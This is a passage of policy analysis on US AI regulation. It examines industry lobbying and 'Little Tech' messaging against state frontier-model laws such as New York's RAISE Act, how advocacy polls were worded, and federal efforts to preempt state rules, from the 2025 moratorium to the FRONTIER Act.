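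The other theme is that the states are copying Europe. In September 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to "stop the Europeanization of American technology policy". He contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" approach with America's "try-first" approach, and cited news reports on how small Europe's technology industry is. Research on the GDPR partly supports him. But Europe was far behind in technology long before the GDPR took effect in 2018 or its AI Act in 2024, so such regulation can explain only part of the gap.

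### The startup message and who pays for it

In the same testimony, Thierer said that European-style rules were especially hard on "Little Tech", a term for tech startups that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz popularized. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to such companies.

Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), helped start the American Innovators Network in April 2025. The other founding partners were Y Combinator, which funds very young startups, and the companies Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph, according to Axios' *Little Tech launches new policy coalition* (2025). The network's first executive director, Vanessa Day, was a vice president at Targeted Victory, the consulting firm that Moffatt founded. By April 2026 the network listed 31 partners, most of them startups.

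Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed the network's lobbying for a veto of the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Critics therefore doubt that the message really comes from startups. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* dismisses the language as "window dressing" for an investor's interests. Those interests overlap with startups', since a venture fund makes money only if its companies succeed. But Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, which frontier-model laws cover, so it has reasons unrelated to small companies for opposing those laws.

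The American Innovators Network claimed in its petition against the RAISE Act, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, that the bill would "crush small startups" and put hundreds of thousands of jobs at risk. It asked visitors to tell Governor Hochul to veto the bill. On a second page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, the network warned that early-stage startups "could be forced to shut down".

### Whether the bills covered startups

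The network's petition argued that "every startup will eventually be covered" because the RAISE Act's $100 million threshold counted spending over a company's whole life. The threshold was cumulative, but it counted only spending on computing for frontier models, so a startup that never trained one could operate for decades without reaching it.

The petition also warned that the bill covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, that cost as little as $5 million. But that figure only determined which models counted. The bill still applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total, enough for about 20 distilled models at $5 million each. The network also argued that more efficient training would bring more startups over the threshold. But efficiency makes each model cheaper to train, which keeps more startups under a threshold set in dollars.

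Companies that merely build products on top of someone else's frontier model were not liable either, as National Law Review noted.

| Law or bill | Who has the main duties | Would an ordinary AI startup be covered? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, with a lower threshold for heavy modification | Very unlikely |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models | Very unlikely |
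| RAISE Act as amended, California SB 53, Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | No |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (replaced) | Developers and deployers of AI used in consequential decisions | Yes, if it sold or used such software |
| State laws on companion chatbots | Companies that offer such chatbots | Often, if it offers one |

The startup message is therefore mostly wrong about frontier-model laws. A few startups raise billions of dollars to train frontier models, and the RAISE Act as passed could have covered them, but they are not the struggling young firms described in the petition.

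The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities, made a better argument than the petition's. In a letter to New York's legislative leaders, it raised the same concern about open models as SB 1047's opponents had, saying the RAISE Act would effectively block the release of frontier open-source models in the state.

After Hochul signed the bill on condition that it be rewritten, the American Innovators Network softened its tone. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, Day wrote that "we ultimately share the intent of the RAISE Act" and thanked Hochul for amendments that recognized the needs of Little Tech. The new revenue test helped startups with large computing budgets and few sales. Day still complained that the law added to a patchwork for "small developers to navigate", although it requires very little of small developers.

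In June 2026 the network sponsored a roundtable in New York, where guests repeated the earlier message that flawed rules could hand the industry to "dominant giants" (Axios, 2026).

### The AI Alliance's advertisements against the RAISE Act

The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM, New York University and Cornell, began running ads titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth" on November 23, 2025, while Hochul was still deciding on the bill. It spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on the ads, which may have reached more than two million people, according to figures from Meta's public ad library cited in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025).

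That is roughly one cent per person. At that price a small group can reach a large audience, but most people probably saw the message only briefly while scrolling, and the figures don't show whether it changed anyone's mind. More than 150 parents had written to Hochul asking her to sign the bill unchanged. No public evidence shows that the ads or the parents' letter affected her decision.

The alliance claimed in its ads that the bill would slow a technology sector "powering 400,000 high-tech jobs". That figure is the size of the sector, not the number of jobs the bill threatened. The alliance mentioned open AI development only in passing, although it was its best argument.

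The universities' membership in the alliance also made the campaign appear to have academic support, which it may not have had. Belonging to the alliance doesn't mean that a university approved its advertising. Field asked nine member institutions whether they knew about the ads, and none had commented when the article appeared.

### Build American AI's campaign for a national standard

The next day, Build American AI launched a much larger campaign, spending $10 million to persuade Congress to override state AI laws, according to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). The group planned television, digital and social media ads, and 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week, an average of about 19 per member of Congress.

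Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but must disclose its donors. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its offshoot, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that runs issue ads and does not have to name its donors.

Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reported that election filings showed only $500,000 going from Leading the Future to Build American AI by the end of 2025. The public therefore cannot tell who paid for most of Build American AI's $10 million campaign. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* reported that the group later had about $50 million in cash and started another campaign, to promote data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

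Transformer also investigated how Build American AI had recruited the more than 500,000 supporters it described as "grassroots" advocates. By early March 2026 the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads that asked people for their contact details, and the ads had received 10 to 12 million views. If nearly all the supporters came from the ads, as Transformer thought likely, each one cost the group about a dollar. Leading the Future's leaders later put the number of supporters at close to a million.

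The ads asked people to help the United States "beat China" and to keep AI jobs at home. Some sounded like calls for regulation, including one that read "Congress must act now". But Transformer found that neither Build American AI nor its affiliates had published details of the national standard they wanted. The group also drafted a letter for supporters to send, asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

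The supporters are apparently real people, and paying for ads to find them is a common political tactic. But someone who responds to an ad about beating China may not know or care about state AI laws, so the length of the list is poor evidence of public support for preemption. Brad Carson, who helps lead the rival group Public First Action, called the list "vaporware".

Public First Action presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was worth $380 billion. Anthropic gave it $20 million, twice the budget announced for Build American AI's campaign, and restricted the money to educating the public about AI policy, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

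### What the polls asked

Both sides say that voters agree with them, and both cite polls. TechNet paid the polling company Morning Consult to survey registered voters in June 2025. In the resulting *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), 71% preferred a single national policy on AI development to separate policies in 50 states. After further questions, most of which presented TechNet's arguments, the figure rose to 76%. When TechNet repeated the poll that November, in its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), the figure rose from 71% to 75%.

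The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, got the opposite result when it asked about blocking state laws. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reports a YouGov survey of 763 people who had voted in 2024. The institute's *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* reports a second survey, which asked about putting preemption in a military spending bill. YouGov also asked nearly 15,000 adults its own question, *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025).

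| Who commissioned the poll | Date | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | June 2025 | A choice between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% to 29% for a national policy; 76% to 24% when asked again |
| TechNet | November 2025 | The same choice | 71% to 29%; then 75% to 25% |
| Institute for Family Studies | June 2025 | Whether Congress should "block states from regulating AI for ten years" | 55% opposed, 18% in favor |
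| Institute for Family Studies | November 2025 | Whether Congress should block state AI regulation through a military spending bill | 57% opposed, 19% in favor |
| YouGov | November 2025 | Whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws | About a third on each side, 30% unsure |

The wording of TechNet's poll favored the group's position. The main question had no "don't know" option, although about a fifth of respondents chose that answer on many of the others. The poll contrasted one national policy with 50 state policies, but did not mention that Congress had passed no general AI law or that a national policy might be weaker than the states'. However, hearing the arguments changed support by only four or five points, so most of the support already existed.

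TechNet also claimed more in its summaries than its poll questions supported. In its June summary, it reported that 69% thought a patchwork would "entrench big AI developers", but it had asked only whether 50 changing sets of laws would make things harder for smaller companies. In November, it reported that most voters thought states should not set "security standards" for AI, but it had asked about "national security standards", which far more people would leave to the federal government.

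The Institute for Family Studies' wording was shorter but also loaded. "Block" sounds harsh, ten years is a long time, and some people may have objected mainly to putting AI policy in a military bill. The institute's questions also didn't offer voters a federal law in exchange. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for stronger protections for children, commissioned a poll on the same ten-year ban. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%, according to *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws* (2025).

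YouGov's own question is probably the best guide to opinion on preemption alone, because no advocacy group commissioned it and respondents could say they were unsure. The results suggest that the public was divided and many people had no firm view.

The results conflict less than either side's publicity suggests, because many people would like one national policy but don't want to stop the states from acting before it exists. In TechNet's June poll, 70% also agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents", which sounds closer to a federal minimum than to a ban on state laws. None of the questions in the table asked whether voters would give up state laws in return for an equally strict federal law.

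Polls also show which messages the public is receptive to. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 37% of respondents gave American leadership in AI the highest possible score for importance to the national interest. But a 2024 poll reported by TIME found that a large majority of voters were skeptical of racing China without domestic rules. Most people therefore share the goal behind the China message but don't necessarily accept its conclusion.

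The James Madison Institute cited a survey by a free-speech group in which 77% of voters said protecting speech should be the government's main priority in AI law. In the same survey, 74% said protecting people from misinformation was more important than protecting free speech, so at least half of the respondents must have agreed with both statements.

Support for regulation itself is stronger. CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, found that 79% of respondents favored requiring AI programs that help make decisions to pass a government test before use, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Such a test would be much stricter than anything in the frontier-model laws of California, New York or Illinois. The result doesn't show whether people want the states or the federal government to run it.

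## The campaign for a federal law that overrides the states

The campaign to have Congress override state AI laws began largely with a blog post that Adam Thierer published on R Street's website on May 29, 2024, twelve days after Governor Polis signed Colorado's AI law. He asked Congress to pause new AI regulation for a "learning period". Congress has since considered a ten-year ban on nearly all state AI rules, a three-year ban on some of them and a narrower limit on frontier-model laws. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these. The lead Democratic sponsor of the main House bill was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive.

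### From a blog post to the budget bill

Six days after the post appeared, Thierer repeated the proposal to Congress's Joint Economic Committee in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024). His moratorium would have restrained the federal government as well as the states. It would have blocked new general-purpose AI regulators, licensing schemes and "open-ended algorithmic liability", and preempted state rules that interfered with a national market. But he wanted exceptions for areas that states traditionally run, including education, insurance and law enforcement. He suggested that the states coordinate light rules among themselves if Congress could not agree on a national framework.

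The following April, Thierer (2025) wrote in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, his comments to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, that comprehensive preemption would be best. But he doubted that Congress could agree on what a federal framework should contain, so he offered a moratorium as "a way out of this predicament". Congress could stop the states first and decide later what, if anything, should replace their laws. At a minimum, he wanted to block frontier-model laws like SB 1047, and he also suggested blocking laws like Colorado's.

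On May 14, 2025, about six weeks after Thierer sent his comments, the same committee approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill, H.R. 1. The House passed the bill on May 22. *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, a news item that the R Street Institute reposted, credits Thierer with proposing the idea. That is good evidence of where the idea came from, but it doesn't show that his comments persuaded the committee, since the committee was hearing similar complaints about state laws from many companies and investors.

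### What the ten-year ban would have blocked

The House clause barred states, counties and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. A guide that R Street published in June, Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, lists four kinds of state law that could have continued:

- laws that mainly remove legal obstacles to AI
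- laws that streamline licensing, permits or zoning in ways that help companies adopt AI
- requirements that federal law also imposes, or that apply equally to comparable systems without AI
- reasonable, cost-based fees that treat AI like comparable technology

The House version was narrower than Thierer's original proposal because it restrained only the states, so Congress and federal agencies could still have regulated AI. It was broader in that it apparently had none of his exceptions for education, insurance and law enforcement. The House version's own first two exceptions protected state laws that eased limits on AI but not laws that imposed them, so Montana could have kept its Right to Compute Act, but New York could not have enforced the RAISE Act.

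Supporters relied heavily on the exception for laws that treat AI like other technology. Frazier and Thierer advised a state worried about AI discrimination in lending to strengthen its rules for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". That advice was probably wrong, because the clause also covered automated decision systems, which it defined to include tools built on statistical modeling or data analytics. A law aimed at all such systems would still have singled out technology that the clause protected. To be safe, a state would have needed a law that also covered lenders who don't use these tools, such as a general ban on discrimination.

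That option doesn't exist for frontier models, because no comparable system without AI could help a novice make a biological weapon or run a cyberattack by itself. A state could have punished the attacker under ordinary criminal law, but until 2035 it could not have required the developer to write a safety plan or report an incident.

The guide was right that the ban would not have left AI lawless for a decade, since general laws would still have applied. Courts might also have read the ban narrowly, because they often presume that Congress does not mean to displace a state's traditional powers unless that intent is clear. But general laws mostly work after someone has been harmed, which makes them weakest against the catastrophic risks that frontier-model bills address.

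### The budget rules and the Senate's rejection

Because the ban was in a budget reconciliation bill, it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, rather than the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from such bills if they have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one. The National Conference of State Legislatures argued that the ban was really about state authority. The ban's supporters replied that it was part of a plan with $500 million in AI spending, and that a uniform national market would increase tax revenue. CCIA's first estimate of the fiscal benefits, published that May, fit this argument.

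R Street did the most visible work. Thierer wrote the guide and told a House subcommittee the day before the House vote that a moratorium would give innovators "some breathing space". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute spoke to the press about the moratorium, and NetChoice and CTA supported it. TechNet commissioned its first poll on a single national policy that June. Chamber of Progress, whose main audience is Democrats, had little chance of winning their votes because the moratorium was in a budget bill that every House Democrat opposed.

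One of those Democrats was Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. In *During AI Hearing, Trahan Blasts GOP’s Massive Giveaway to Big Tech*, published by her office, she attacked the ban as a Republican favor to large technology companies. A year later she co-wrote the leading preemption bill.

The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. By then the Senate version made the ban a condition of federal broadband money, which made it easier to defend under the Byrd rule but also threatened funds that rural states wanted. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the ban, and the Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, objected too, so Republican senators could oppose it without siding with Democrats. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, its main Senate sponsor, tried to save it by agreeing with Senator Marsha Blackburn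 of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on children's safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn withdrew within about a day because she thought the deal still protected the companies too well. Opposition was not as broad as the final vote, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to lose, but the collapse of the compromise suggests that supporters lacked a majority for the shorter version too.

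### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the yearly defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December, after members of both parties objected. Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Through it, Trump also tried to deny states with "onerous" AI laws the money left over from a $42 billion broadband program after states have paid for new connections. The order also directed White House officials to recommend a law preempting state rules that conflict with the administration's policy, according to *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting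 Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026).

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order could not do what the moratorium would have done. The task force has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law forbids the state's rule. Its first case, in Colorado, stalled when the legislature replaced the law being challenged.

A state that lost broadband money under the funding condition would have had a good legal case. The Supreme Court lets Congress attach conditions to federal grants as long as the conditions are clear, but Congress created the broadband program in 2021 without mentioning AI laws, and the Senate had just rejected a similar condition. The threat may still have discouraged some legislators, since a state might prefer to avoid a long lawsuit. It didn't discourage Governor Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act eight days later, or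 the governors of Connecticut and Illinois.

The groups still needed Congress to pass a federal law, and in January 2026 Americans for Prosperity organized a coalition letter supporting one. On March 20 the White House published the recommendations that the order had called for. They have seven parts, starting with children's safety. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that they do not bind Congress. Another firm, Morgan Lewis, advised companies to prepare for overlap between state rules and possible federal legislation in its client note *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of the Debate* (2026).

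The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", close to what the associations wanted. CCIA's president, Matthew Schruers, welcomed the framework's urgency but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", Broadband Breakfast reported. CCIA was thus already concerned that a uniform federal law could also be strict.

### The June draft: three years and a federal safety law

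Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had long supported preemption, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still have regulated what happens once a company releases a model or builds it into a product.

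Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft also contained a federal safety law. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains that large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits. They would also have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether their plans reduced catastrophic risk enough. This requirement goes further than the Illinois audit, which does not judge the plan itself. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the federal center that tests AI models, up from $15 million.

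Trahan's office described the draft as "federalizing" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could preempt all three. Both descriptions are fair, because the draft would have replaced the states' duties with similar national ones and let state attorneys general help enforce them.

The draft would have removed more from two other California laws. It would have ended AB 2013's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, at least for non-frontier developers, and replaced part of SB 942, the law on identifying AI-generated content, with voluntary standards. Preemption would therefore have freed companies from some duties that TechNet, CCIA and NetChoice had accepted in 2024.

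Advocates of state regulation had tried to stop the draft before it appeared. Tech Oversight (2026) and other organizations wrote to Trahan on May 21 that they were "deeply troubled" by her talks with Obernolte, and urged her to reject any deal that preempted state laws. After the release, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, said the draft threatened state laws protecting artists, civil rights and children (MacKenzie, in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*).

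That warning was partly exaggerated. The draft left in place general laws on civil rights, copyright and child sexual abuse material, as well as rules on how companies deploy AI. But the line between development and deployment is hard to draw. If a state required chatbots to refuse to encourage suicide, a company might have to change how it trained the model to comply. The company could argue that the rule regulated development, while the state would say that it regulated a product. Courts would have had to decide many such cases, possibly for most of the three years.

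Conservatives also objected. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called the plan a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

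### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan answered some of the critics on July 23 with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says this restriction would not affect general laws, laws protecting minors, or rules for companies and people that use AI.

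The same summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. This is hard to reconcile with the word "new", since all three had already become law. A state could argue that the bill leaves its existing duties in place and blocks only additional ones. Developers would cite the summary, but courts give more weight to a law's text than to a sponsor's description of it.

The narrower clause also has a gap that the associations would dislike, because it covers rules about transparency, audits and incident reports but not a ban on releasing dangerous models, such as the one in SB 1047. California could therefore claim that the FRONTIER Act didn't stop it from enacting such a ban. A court might still decide that the ban conflicted with the federal system as a whole, but the bill would not settle the question clearly. As introduced, it could block the disclosure laws that several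 developers support while leaving room for the kind of law that the industry fought hardest.

In return for this limited preemption, developers would face stricter rules than in any state:

| Subject | State frontier-model laws | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers have the fuller duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
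| Outside review | A yearly audit in Illinois, none in the other two states | A yearly audit; the largest developers also need continuing assessments |
| Power to stop a model | None | The commerce secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million for each day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

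A developer that failed to publish its safety plan for 30 days could face a federal penalty of up to $30 million. The federal coverage test would also include well-funded startups with few sales, which the states' revenue test excludes.

The bill would also help the industry by protecting the organizations that assess the largest developers. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), people harmed by a frontier model generally could not sue these assessors, even under state law, unless the assessor had committed willful misconduct. This would probably make assessors easier to find, but it would also weaken their incentive to be careful.

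State attorneys general could enforce many of the federal duties. But if the federal attorney general sued a developer over its outside assessments, states could not sue over the same violation, and a court would suspend any state suit already under way. Trahan's office had said in June that shared enforcement meant the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". That is true if the federal government does nothing, but a federal attorney general who sued and accepted a weak settlement could still prevent the states from getting a better result.

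The sponsors defended the bill with the same argument the associations used. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards, instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). By 2026 Democrats were also making the patchwork argument, but in support of audits and emergency powers that most of the groups had opposed or never requested.

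The bill won over some safety advocates. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI, said the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions should inspire confidence", in a statement that Capitol Releases republished. Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising the bill on July 28, but CCIA was not among them.

Senate negotiators were moving in a similar direction. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would revive, at the federal level, a duty of care that California had dropped when it moved from SB 1047 to SB 53.

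### Why a federal floor falls short for the groups

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that changed its preemption clause to "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and states can demand more. The federal minimum wage works this way, and about 30 states set a higher one. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear how the bill would determine whether a state law is more protective.

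That question is easy to answer for some rules and difficult for others. A 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is stricter than a 15-day one. But if a state let developers skip the federal audit in exchange for giving inspectors permanent access to their models, developers and state officials could argue for years about whether the audit or the access was more protective.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | For how long | New federal duties |
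|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Nearly all rules specific to AI | Ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Rules specifically on developing models | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits and outside assessments |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | The summary gives no end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders |
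| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 outline | Only weaker frontier rules | Not yet clear | Full text not released |

Since the 2025 ban on state AI laws failed, federal proposals have offered the groups less preemption and more regulation. A federal floor, which would let states pass stricter laws, is the worst version for them because relief from state laws was the main thing they wanted in exchange for federal rules. A developer would have to comply with both the federal law and any stricter state law, including Illinois's yearly audit if it differed from the federal one. California could still set a standard that companies followed nationwide, and a state legislature could pass another bill like SB 1047.

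A strong federal floor might reduce the differences between states even without full preemption. Many state legislators have said they acted because Congress didn't, and the FRONTIER Act would require most of what the three state laws do, so some states might decide they had nothing to add. But a trade association can't promise its members that all 50 legislatures will refrain from adding requirements, whereas full preemption would give members legal certainty.

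None of the main groups appears to have endorsed the floor as of early December 2026. On December 1, CCIA was still calling for a consistent national approach. CTA wants Congress to preempt state AI laws, and the U.S. Chamber still promotes a federal learning period. Their opponents have changed position more. Trahan first condemned preemption, then drafted it, and then removed most of its force. Some safety groups that had opposed the ten-year ban were willing to work with the FRONTIER Act's sponsors.

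### Whether Congress may override the states

Congress clearly has power to regulate AI models that companies sell across state lines, and valid federal law prevails over state law. The best constitutional argument for opponents of preemption is narrower and relies on *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. The Court explained that Congress can regulate people and companies but can't tell state legislatures what laws to pass, so a federal law that preempts state law has to regulate private parties in some way.

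The 2025 ban was vulnerable to this objection because it barred states from enforcing their laws but placed no federal duties on AI developers. But the Court in *Murphy* approved of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' fares, routes and services, because it effectively gave airlines a federal right to make those choices. Supporters could argue that the AI ban likewise gave developers a right to operate free of state AI rules, and they would probably have won. The FRONTIER Act would be much safer on this point because it places duties directly on developers.

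Frazier and Thierer cite airlines, banking and medicines as precedents for national rules. These examples support preemption better than they support a moratorium. When Congress stopped states from setting air fares, federal officials still enforced aircraft safety standards. National banks have federal supervisors, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews new medicines.

### Who gets to decide

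A federal law would address the complaint that California sets AI rules for voters in Ohio, because every state elects members of Congress. It would also be easier to change than 50 state laws if it turned out to be mistaken.

The ten-year ban was a poor answer to the complaint that California was setting rules for people in other states. People in Ohio would have escaped California's rules but lost the power to make their own, and no national rule would have taken their place. The ban's supporters also tried to pass it through bills that Congress was under pressure to pass for other reasons, first on the budget and then on defense. This was legal, and both parties do it, but it's hard to present a measure as the considered choice of the whole country when its sponsors are trying to avoid a separate vote on it. The FRONTIER Act is stronger on this point because Obernolte and Trahan introduced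 it as a standalone bill with sponsors from both parties.

Supporters of a moratorium reply that it would be temporary. In the 2024 post, Thierer wrote that it would help people learn by "testing predictions and policies before advancing new rules". It would have given companies time to develop AI and researchers time to study it. But a ban on new AI rules would also have prevented states from testing policies that Congress might later want to copy, such as outside audits in Illinois.

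The two precedents that Thierer cites show that temporary bans can also last a long time. Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act in 1998 as a three-year measure, kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. The limit on federal safety rules for commercial spaceflight dates from 2004 and now runs until 2028. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will reconsider the question on time. Once companies have planned around an exemption, they have good reason to lobby for its renewal.

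The next Congress will probably decide between a floor and stronger preemption. The House sent H.R. 9925 to two committees the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic majority would probably start from the party's own AI framework instead of Trahan's deal with Obernolte. The associations would then need Democratic votes in the House as well as 60 votes in the Senate.
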